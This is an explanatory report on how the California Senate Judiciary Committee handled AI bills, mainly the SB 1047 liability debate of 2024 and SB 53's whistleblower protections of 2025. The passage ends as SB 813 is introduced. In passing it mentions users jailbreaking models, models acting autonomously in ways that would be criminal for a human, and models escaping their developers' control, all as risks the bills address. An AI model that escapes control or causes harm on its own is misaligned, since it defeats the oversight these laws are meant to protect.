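# The California Senate Judiciary Committee and artificial intelligence bills

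## What the committee does and how it reviews a bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee is a standing committee of the California State Senate, the upper house of the state's legislature. It examines bills on civil law and the courts before the full Senate votes on them. Its members can pass a bill, stop it, or support it only if the text is changed. In 2024 and 2025, many of California's bills on artificial intelligence (AI) came before the committee, mostly because they created legal duties and let someone sue over a breach.

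*Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, the committee's description of its work, lists bills that amend the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure, and the Evidence, Family and Probate Codes. It also lists bills on courts and judges, bills on liens and claims, and bills "relating to privacy and consumer protection". It does not mention AI, so an AI bill reaches the committee under one of those headings. For example, a bill that lets the Attorney General or an injured person sue a developer changes civil liability, and one that restricts the copying of a person's voice or face concerns privacy.

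### The path of a bill

The Senate Rules Committee, which the Senate's leader chairs, refers each new Senate bill to one or more policy committees, which judge a bill's substance rather than its cost. AI bills often go to two. In late March 2024 the Senate Governmental Organization Committee had three AI bills: SB 892 on the state's purchases of AI services, SB 893 on a research hub, and SB 896 on state agencies' use of generative AI. ("SB" stands for Senate Bill, "AB" for Assembly Bill.) By mid-April all three were also on the agenda of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, as its *April 16, 2024 Bill Hearing* (2024) shows.

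A bill that costs the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee, where some bills stall. SB 313, a 2023 proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, stalled there. The remaining bills go to the Senate floor, then through committees and a floor vote in the Assembly, and finally to the governor. In 2024, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *California privacy AI legislation tracker*, members had until February 16 to introduce bills and until May 24 to pass them in the first house. The second house had until August 31 to pass them, and the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto them.

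The committee sometimes hears a bill twice. On the evening of August 26, 2026, it heard two bills whose texts had changed since their introduction. The text of one had changed just five days earlier. The vice chair, Roger Niello, complained about "gut and amend" bills, in which an author replaces the contents of an existing bill late in the session. He asked what would happen if the committee waited until January, but he voted for the newer of the two bills.

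### Members and chair

The committee has thirteen members. *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments*, from the Office of Senator Monique Limón, lists eleven Democrats and two Republicans, Niello and Suzette Martinez Valladares. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was a member in both 2025 and 2026. He wrote SB 1047, the 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, and its 2025 successor, SB 53.

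Thomas Umberg, a Democrat from Santa Ana, chaired the committee throughout the period covered here. His interest in AI goes back to at least 2019, when he wrote SB 444. That bill would have asked the University of California to let its law schools at Berkeley and Irvine join a pilot project on AI tools for people who go to court without a lawyer. It treated AI as a way to widen access to the courts, whereas SB 1047, which later came before him, dealt with catastrophic risks. His most visible contribution across AI bills as chair was a shared definition of AI, which his staff drafted in 2024.

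### From letters to the vote

The review begins with position letters, in which organizations state whether they support or oppose the bill. Letters are due by noon on the Tuesday before the hearing. Late letters go into the official record, but the committee's lawyers may leave them out of the staff analysis, the report they publish before the hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for April 8 lists five staff lawyers and 24 bills for that afternoon.

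The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), is a good example of how these analyses are organized. Counsel first set out existing law, including the Civil Code's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". They then summarize the bill, comment on its weak points, quote the letters at length, list supporters and opponents, and describe related bills.

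Staff use the comments to push for changes to a bill. Sometimes the bill's author has already accepted an amendment, as when Wiener agreed to delete a leftover phrase from SB 1047's definition of the models it covered. Other changes are only advice. For the bill's planned public computing cluster, counsel wrote that the author "may wish to" add safeguards against capture by large companies.

At the hearing, the chair may ask the bill's author to accept the amendments on the record. In *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, a transcript from the nonprofit news organization CalMatters, Umberg asked Senator Nancy Skinner whether she took the amendments "as proposed in the analysis on page eight, comment number four", and she did. Much of the bargaining happens before the hearing. On April 2, 2024, the day SB 1047 was due for its hearing, Senator Josh Becker began presenting a bill on electric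 home appliances by accepting amendments. Two housing industry representatives then said that earlier changes had ended their opposition.

Umberg's ground rules limit each side to two main witnesses, who get two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else may give only a name, an affiliation and a position, which the committee calls "me too" testimony. Members then ask questions, and the bill's author closes. Umberg announced nearly the same rules for 2026, with exceptions allowed by prior arrangement, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026).

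A contested bill gets eight minutes of main testimony. On April 21, 2026, Umberg announced that there were 44 bills, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). If every bill had used its full eight minutes, main testimony alone would have taken nearly six hours. An organization with a complicated objection to a liability clause has a better chance of explaining it in a letter a week before the hearing than in testimony.

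A member moves the bill, and the committee secretary calls the roll. The motion usually names the bill's next stop, such as "do pass" to Appropriations. If members are missing, the chair puts the bill "on call", which keeps the roll open so they can add their votes later in the hearing. Being absent or not voting can have the same effect as voting no. For example, the *Committee Rules* of the Senate's newer Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee require yes votes from a majority of the whole membership. In a committee of thirteen, such a rule would require seven yes votes, however many members are present. Senators who dislike a bill but don't want to oppose it can "lay off", or not vote.

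The chair puts uncontested bills on the consent calendar, a group of bills that the committee passes in one vote without presentation or testimony. Eight of the 24 bills on the agenda for April 8, 2025, were marked for consent, including SB 53. SB 243 on chatbots and SB 420 on automated decision systems (software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people) were not, so their authors had to present them.

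### A common definition of artificial intelligence

In the SB 1047 analysis, counsel also considered other bills, noting that dozens of AI bills were moving through the Legislature and that California law did not yet define AI. They wanted the bills to share one definition, as bills had done a few years earlier for "social media platform". Without a shared definition, a company's product could count as AI under one statute but not another.

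Counsel compared definitions of artificial intelligence from the state's privacy agency, a 2020 federal statute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act. They said the committee had worked out the resulting definition with Wiener and other stakeholders. It covers any engineered or machine-based system that "infers" from its input what outputs to produce, if those outputs can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The word "engineered" came from NIST, and most of the rest came from the OECD's definition. Counsel cut the OECD's examples of outputs, such as predictions and recommendations, as unnecessary.

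The word "infers" largely determines what the definition covers. On a natural reading, it includes a spam filter that learned from examples but excludes a payroll program that only applies fixed formulas. The definition doesn't consider a system's size or danger, so it does little to determine whom a bill will burden, and each bill's author still has to add a threshold. SB 1047, for example, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models of similar ability.

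In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2885, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which put a uniform definition of artificial intelligence into several California codes. The definition is a close variant of the one the committee's staff proposed that year in their analysis of SB 1047. It keeps the engineered or machine-based system, the inference from input and the influence on physical or virtual environments, and rewords the part about autonomy. This proposal probably had the broadest effect of any in the staff's analysis, since SB 1047 itself never became law.

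### Who writes to the committee

For SB 1047, the staff listed 41 supporters and nine opponents, but these counts are a poor measure of influence. Many of the supporters were small, including AI safety research groups, student societies, start-ups and investors, along with a district council of iron workers. Nearly all the opponents were trade associations that each represent many companies, such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Association of National Advertisers.

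Two years later, at an April 2026 hearing, all five spoke against SB 923, a bill to widen consumers' right to have businesses delete their data, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Two weeks after that, TechNet opposed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, unless its author amended it.

The supporters mostly differed from bill to bill. Privacy and consumer groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Consumer Reports backed SB 923, while therapists' associations and unions backed SB 903. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, spoke for both of these 2026 bills, but none of the organizations that spoke for either was among SB 1047's 41 supporters. Three bills are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect, because a trade association has members to defend whatever the subject, while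 a group that works on extinction risk has no particular reason to speak for a bill on data deletion.

The industry groups make similar arguments from bill to bill. They say that definitions are vague or will soon be out of date, that the costs of compliance will outweigh the benefits, and that California should not add to "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" while federal agencies are writing standards. They also often ask for specific edits. One of the Chamber of Commerce's requests on SB 923 was to change an "and" to an "or" so that an online business could offer customers a web form instead of an email address.

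Supporters tend to argue that a bill addresses a harm existing law does not cover, and that the duties it imposes are modest. Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047, wrote that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies". Opponents can reply that a company that already follows a practice voluntarily may still object to being sued over it.

The newer California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition but does not list "support if amended", according to its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026). Its lists of supporters and opponents therefore include an opponent who would drop the objection if one clause were changed, but not a supporter who wants one clause changed.

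### The division of jurisdiction in 2026

That newer committee took over part of Judiciary's role. Limón, the Senate's leader, created the Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, effective February 1, 2026, and made Christopher Cabaldon, a Democrat from Yolo County, its chair. It held its first hearing on April 6. Its subjects include data privacy, artificial intelligence, digital technologies and the security of personal information, according to its *Welcome to the Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*.

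The two committees' jurisdictions overlap on paper, because Judiciary's website still listed privacy and consumer protection in June 2026. Umberg, Wiener and Eloise Gómez Reyes sat on both committees. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Hearings* (2026) shows that Christian Kurpiewski, Judiciary's deputy chief counsel in April 2025, became the new committee's chief consultant. The SB 1047 analysis bears the initials CK, so he very likely wrote it.

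In practice, Cabaldon's new committee examines the technology first, and Judiciary then reviews some of the bills for their legal consequences. SB 1119, on children's safety and companion chatbots, came before Cabaldon's committee on April 20. Judiciary approved it the next day and sent it to Appropriations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News California AI Bills Committee April 22 2026* (2026). SB 867, which would ban companion chatbots in toys, went straight from Cabaldon's committee to Appropriations.

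At the April 6 hearing, Umberg gave an example of what Judiciary looks for when he told Becker that SB 923, which was going to Judiciary next, might infringe speech that the First Amendment protects. Becker answered that the concern applied to his next bill, SB 1142, on digital replicas of people's faces and voices, and Umberg withdrew the remark.

Cabaldon's committee now seems to handle broad questions about AI risk. It scheduled a hearing for October 21, 2026, titled "Understanding the Contours of the AI Threatscape", with papers on frontier AI safety and the loss of human control over AI. "We regulate barbers and cosmetologists much more severely than we do AI," Cabaldon said at the April 20 hearing (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). An agency oversees barbers and adjusts the rules for their trade, but he said legislators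 have to come up with the answers for AI themselves.

Umberg still chaired Judiciary on August 26, 2026, when he said his ground rules had not changed in eight years, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). Limón's appointments covered only the remainder of the 2025–26 session. When a witness asked whether this was his last hearing, Umberg said it was not, and he closed the meeting by saying he would pretend there was one more.

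## Developer liability: the SB 1047 hearing of April 2024

On April 2, 2024, the committee considered Wiener's SB 1047. Senators had to decide whether companies that train the most powerful AI models should be held liable in court for failing to guard against catastrophes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covers the March 20 version of the bill.

### What the March 20 version required

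The bill applied to "covered models", mainly those that used more than 10^26 computing operations in total during training. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. Wiener told staff that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25, a tenth as many. A model could also be covered if it had similar ability, as measured by common benchmarks (standard tests of performance).

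A developer's duties depended on whether the model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could make certain harms much easier to cause. These harms were the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of similar severity. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wanted the dollar minimums removed. It argued that early tests could hardly show how many dollars of damage a cyberattack would do, and that a model able to help with such attacks needed attention regardless of the amount.

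Before training a model, a developer would have to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The finding would have to include a safety margin and allow for later modifications to the model. The developer would certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

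A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model, but it took on further duties:

- **Before training:** protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, follow outside safety guidance, and write a detailed safety protocol. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophic misuse remained, training could not begin.
- **After training:** test the model and consider the finding again.
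- **Before release:** if the finding was still out of reach, add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
- **After release:** certify compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue if there was "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating these rules. The court could order a shutdown, deletion of the model, or damages for people harmed, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The analysis mentions no private right of action (a right for injured people to sue under the bill itself), though the bill left their rights under other laws intact.

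### Whether developers could begin training

The opponents' most serious objection was that nobody could comply with the bill. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that a developer has to train a model to test it. They said that if the bill required proof of safety before training, developers would be in "a perpetual catch-22" and could not build frontier models at all.

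Staff replied that the coalition had misread the text. Developers had to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and a developer that could not make it could still go ahead if it followed the safeguards. Staff expected that most developers would not be able to make the finding.

Staff were right about the wording. The finding worked as an exemption for plainly harmless models, and Wiener soon rewrote the bill to make that clear. The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) says a developer "may" rather than "shall" consider whether a model qualifies, and renames the finding a "limited duty exemption". It also lets a developer qualify without training the model, by showing that it would be weaker than an existing model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had the exemption.

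Part of the objection still holds. A developer without the exemption still had to judge, before training, whether an unreasonable risk remained, when there was no finished model to test. CalChamber also kept using the original argument. Its report on the hearing described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training. On April 23, a week after Wiener had dropped the term, its witness in the next committee was still objecting to "positive safety determinations".

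### Where staff agreed with the opponents

Staff accepted much of the complaint about vagueness. They asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". They called the rule on outside guidance "arguably overly vague" because it required developers to follow industry best practices and the standards of unnamed organizations. Wiener had deliberately left the rule open because the field was changing. Staff noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil injuries, but worried that too many of the bill's definitions used the word. They wanted concrete standards so that developers would know what to do and prosecutors could hold them to it.

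For that second reason, staff suggested stronger oversight, perhaps through independent audits. The opponents had not asked for this, but the Future of Life Institute had, writing that large companies "should not be grading their own homework".

Staff were less receptive to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Staff answered that the industry's own leaders had said otherwise. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and seven large AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. This is good evidence that people who build the models took the danger seriously, but it does not show that SB 1047's particular duties would reduce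 it. Staff left that question to further negotiation.

### The testimony

Umberg opened by calling the bill "among the most important" of the year, according to CalMatters' transcript. He had received requests for more testimony but kept to the usual two witnesses per side.

Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, compared AI with social media, which she said society had failed to control while her peers became addicted to it. She said responsibility fell to California because Congress had stalled. Nathan Calvin spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a San Francisco research organization. He said that four years earlier OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten, while current ones could write software. He also cited federal concern that the next generation might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and said that Geoffrey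 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, supported the bill.

CalChamber's Ronak Daylami objected mainly that the bill would make developers liable for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even when someone else had "jailbroken" the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). CalChamber argued in its letter that the user who intended the harm should be liable. It added that developers who release their models openly cannot monitor or shut down every copy.

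The witness for Chamber of Progress said the state should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than models. She also argued that the bill protected large companies. It put its main duties on new models and exempted "derivative" ones, meaning modified versions or copies of existing models. She thought this would burden newcomers, especially once cheaper computing brought smaller firms over the threshold. Wiener replied that Chamber of Progress itself represented Google, Meta and Amazon, and that many start-ups supported him. This was a fair point about motives, but it did not address cheaper computing. Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked the opponents for "actual language, not a concept". Wiener said he had not agreed to any amendment on the subject.

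Umberg also said he had received only two letters of opposition, along with "a bazillion phone calls". The staff analysis lists nine opposing organizations, which is probably consistent with his count, because it quotes one letter from Chamber of Progress and another from the coalition, which could include the other eight.

### What the senators said

Dave Min, a Democrat with a background in banking law, doubted that California could regulate AI well. He said that state banking regulators earned less than federal ones and had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank badly. He feared that companies would claim to have complied under a weak state regulator, then cite California's law to argue against a stronger federal one. Wiener answered that the bill set rules and let the Attorney General sue over violations, but required no licenses or government approval before release. Min urged him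 to narrow the bill to what the state could do well, and said he would vote for it.

Niello said he could not support the bill as it stood but would not oppose it, because he respected the effort. He mainly doubted that California's rules could do much about dangerous models built elsewhere. Wiener said the concentration of AI companies in the state gave it unusual influence.

Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, called $500 million "a very high threshold", described the bill as a starting point, and moved it. María Elena Durazo was concerned about who would benefit. She said millions of Californians still lacked a simple internet connection and AI could leave the same people behind. Wiener pointed to the bill's planned public computing cluster and its rules on fair pricing, but acknowledged that these were not exactly what she had in mind.

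### Umberg's questions about liability

Before leaving for another commitment, Umberg put a series of problems on the record. He and Wiener had already discussed several of them in private.

Umberg first said he did not believe that the state could put everything into operation on January 1, 2025, given its budget and its own technology. Wiener was willing to phase in parts of the bill but wanted the safety evaluations to start quickly. Umberg then said he had heard that the computing threshold would soon be out of date, and suggested letting the Frontier Model Division change it. Wiener had not considered this but was open to it.

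Umberg asked whether "reasonable cause" in the bill meant probable cause, reasonable suspicion or something else, since those terms have established meanings. Wiener conceded that the bill did not define the phrase. He said the Attorney General doesn't normally have to meet such a threshold to file a civil suit, so the bill should either define the phrase or drop it.

The longest exchange on liability concerned **joint and several liability**, the rule that any one of several liable parties can be made to pay the full damages. Wiener wanted to prevent a company from escaping liability because a jury had put 80% of the blame on someone overseas. Umberg worried that a US company that was 1% responsible would have to pay everything when a foreign company was 99% responsible.

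If the model cost $100 million to develop, not counting labor, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million. If each company paid according to its share of the blame, the American company would owe $100,000. Under the joint rule, it could owe the full $10 million, and for a later violation $30 million instead of $300,000. It might have a claim against the foreign company for the difference, but that claim is worth little if courts cannot enforce it.

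The staff analysis applies the joint rule to penalties, whereas Umberg spoke of damages. The distinction matters because the model's cost limits the penalty but not the damages. If an attack did $500 million of damage, a developer's 1% share would be $5 million, but under joint liability it could owe the full $500 million. Wiener offered to work on "guardrails" against extreme results.

Umberg also saw a conflict between two clauses on mistakes. One treated a developer as compliant despite a good-faith error about its model's safety if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The other did not protect a developer that relied on an unreasonable finding, such as one that overlooked a risk another developer had already identified. The bill did not make clear which clause applied to an honest but unreasonable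 mistake. Wiener agreed that the two needed "harmonization".

The bill directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. Umberg said the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, normally did this work, and Wiener said he did not want to intrude on the council's role. Umberg then noted that the bill did not provide for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and that courts could not award them for a statutory violation unless the bill authorized them. Wiener agreed to work on that too.

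### The vote and the April amendments

The committee passed the bill 9–0, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024) shows. All nine votes came from Democrats, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The two Republicans, Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote. Wilk later said he had abstained because much of the subject was over his head. After reading more about AI, he supported the bill in the next committee, preferring to "err on the side of safety".

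The amendments Wiener accepted at the hearing were minor. They corrected the drafting error in the definition of a covered model, adopted the shared definition of AI and added coauthors. None dealt with Umberg's questions about liability, so the senators were relying on Wiener's promise to keep working on them.

On April 23, Wiener told the next committee that his exchange with Umberg had led to further amendments, including one that deleted the clause on joint and several liability, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). But he explained that he had removed the clause because existing law already provided for such liability, and he did not intend to change that law. The deletion therefore left Umberg's 1% company exposed to a large claim for damages wherever existing law allowed one.

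### What became of Umberg's points

The final text, the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dealt with all seven points in some way.

| Umberg's point | Amendments Wiener listed on April 23 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in | None | Audits and civil penalties for harm or imminent threats start in 2026; a state agency issues regulations by 2027; no delay for the main safety duties |
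| Computing threshold | Frontier Model Division may issue guidance on which models are covered | State agency sets the threshold from 2027 and updates it yearly |
| "Reasonable cause" | None | No such condition on suits by the Attorney General |
| Joint and several liability | Clause deleted | Applies only to affiliated companies that arranged their structure to avoid liability |
| Good-faith error | Relationship between the two clauses clarified | Both clauses gone, along with the safety determination |
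| Jury instructions | Judicial Council's authority clarified | No provision |
| Punitive damages | Included in the Attorney General's damages | Expressly available |

The threshold changed most. A June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose computing power would cost more than $100 million, and dropped the alternative test based on performance. The cost floor addressed Chamber of Progress's warning about start-ups by excluding models that became cheap to train, but it would also exclude a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply. Under the final bill, the agency could adjust the number of operations but not remove the cost floor, so it had only part of the flexibility Umberg had asked for.

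The final bill also changed the basis of liability from whether a developer could exclude a hazardous capability to whether it took "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It listed factors for courts to weigh, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. The word "reasonable", which had troubled staff, remained, but the new standard was closer to the negligence law that judges already apply. The bill now required developers only to "consider" industry practice and official guidance, and it made independent audits compulsory.

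CalChamber wanted liability to fall on the user, but the bill did not do this. It excluded harms to which a model had not materially contributed, but voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. Penalties stayed at 10% and 30%, but were now calculated on the cost of computing power alone.

Umberg's influence is clearest in the April amendments, because Wiener attributed them to his exchange with Umberg. The later changes came while the bill was moving through other committees, and those committees and industry may have influenced them as much as Umberg did.

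The full Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so none of its liability rules took effect.

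## Whistleblowers, safe harbors and the "autonomous AI" defense: bills of 2025

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. Its first version protected employees who warn of danger and left developers' liability unchanged. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already prohibited employers from silencing or punishing employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. That covers most serious hazards in older industries, because those hazards usually violate a safety rule. AI had few such rules, so an engineer who found that a model could help someone build a weapon might have had no violation to report.

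The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the April 8 hearing, quotes a letter in which the bill's sponsors made this argument. The sponsors added that AI companies' confidentiality agreements often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect.

SB 1047, as the committee heard it in 2024, set safety rules for developers and protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was not complying with the bill. SB 53 had no such rules in April 2025, so Wiener wrote it to protect employees who reported the danger itself.

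### What the committee approved

The April version applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. It protected employees who reported a "critical risk". This meant a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of four ways:

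- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack
- conduct by the model itself, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Employees could also report that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed these risks. They could report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill did not protect disclosures to journalists.

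Developers also had to let employees report anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, an employee needed only a good-faith belief that there was a critical risk. The company had to send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and, every quarter, show the reports to its officers and directors, except any the employee had accused. The sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes.

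### How a dismissal case would work

Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that her company's new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Two months later the company fires her, citing missed deadlines, and she sues.

A whistleblower first has to show that the bill protected her report, which means she had reasonable cause to believe there was a critical risk. She doesn't have to prove that a disaster would have happened.

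She then has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It need not be the main reason. An email in which her manager complains about the report might be enough, especially if the company fired her soon afterwards.

If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. Suppose the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired her for the missed deadlines alone. The company would win on that point under the ordinary civil standard, but here it would probably lose. It would have a better chance with consistent records showing that it had fired other engineers for the same lapses.

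California's general whistleblower law already divides the burden this way. SB 53 extended the rule to reports of danger that broke no law.

The engineer could also ask for a temporary court order before trial. The judge would have to consider whether her dismissal might frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal would not suspend the order. If she won, the court could make the company pay her attorney's fees.

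### Consent in April, opposition in July

Counsel proposed no amendments. They said whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when companies put profit ahead of public welfare. They did not ask how an employee could tell whether a risk threatened 100 people or only 80, although the Future of Life Institute had raised a similar problem with SB 1047's dollar minimums.

Sixteen organizations supported SB 53, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition by its deadline. The bill was on the committee's *Consent Calendar* (2025), so nobody testified, and it passed 13–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

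The lack of opposition is unsurprising, since the bill did not regulate how companies built, tested or released models. That summer, industry groups objected to a whistleblower clause in AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors. They argued in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that section 1102.5 already gave employees robust protection. The argument was stronger against AB 1405, because AB 1405 protected only reports that an auditor was breaking its rules.

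SB 53 passed the full Senate 37–0 on May 28. On June 17, a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the SB 1047 veto published its final report on frontier AI. On July 8, Wiener amended the bill to add safety-disclosure duties based on that report. Developers of the largest models would have to publish their safety protocols and a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious safety incidents within 15 days.

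The whistleblower section grew too. It now covered contractors and stopped developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By then, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

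Wiener narrowed the bill in early September. In a second analysis, for September 11, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes made to address the opposition's concerns. Among other things, he dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. Anthropic supported the bill by this point. CalChamber and TechNet still opposed it unless amended, though staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

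The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12. The Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29. The Senate did not send the bill back to Judiciary, so the committee never reviewed the final whistleblower text.

### What changed in the whistleblower text

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower than the April version in some ways and broader in others.

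| | Version the committee approved | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a foundation model | Trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Protected people | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Scale of harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
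| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Other protected reports | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any violation of the new disclosure law |
| Anonymous channel | All covered developers | Only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Burden of proof, court orders, attorney's fees | Included | Kept |

The biggest loss is that fewer people can use the law. Under the April version of the bill, the engineer's job title made no difference. Under the enacted law, she has this protection if her job is testing models for weapons risks, but probably not if she writes billing software and came across the test results by chance.

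The risk must also be a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The enacted law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. The April text would have covered an employee's warning that a model makes human hackers far more effective, but the change on cyberattacks means the final text may not.

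On the other hand, halving the casualty threshold extends the law to smaller disasters. The enacted law also forbids contracts that block protected reports, whereas the committee's version covered only rules, regulations and policies. This change addresses the sponsors' complaint about confidentiality agreements.

The disclosure duties also expanded what employees can report under section 1102.5. A large developer now has to follow its own published safety framework. If it releases a model in breach of that framework, even the billing programmer can report the violation under that section, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. She still lacks protection if she reports a danger that involves no violation.

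### Was the protection hollowed out?

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, argued that late amendments had left most AI workers unprotected. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported the early draft, told the outlet that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people and threats. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, also criticized the narrower definition. Newsom's expert group had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

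The news organization also reported that most protected reports must concern harm that has already happened, which appears to be a misreading. The law's list of "critical safety incidents" consists mostly of events that have already caused harm, but the whistleblower section uses that list to define which employees it covers. Those employees can report a risk of catastrophe, and they need only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Wiener was therefore right to tell the reporter that the law protects warnings both before and after harm.

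He was less convincing when he called it a "very bold new step" to protect reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads already do this, and that they also cover contractors.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsors, defended the narrower text as a compromise. He said that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets. But SB 53 already limited protected reports to government authorities and people inside the company, and the enacted law exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Those limits address much of the concern about trade secrets without excluding most of the staff. Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved, so it is unclear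 who asked for this change.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should give the first official indication of how often employees use the law.

### SB 813: legal protection for certified AI

SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. People injured by AI still had to rely mainly on California's general rule that everyone must take ordinary care. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, proposed an exception to that rule in SB 813.

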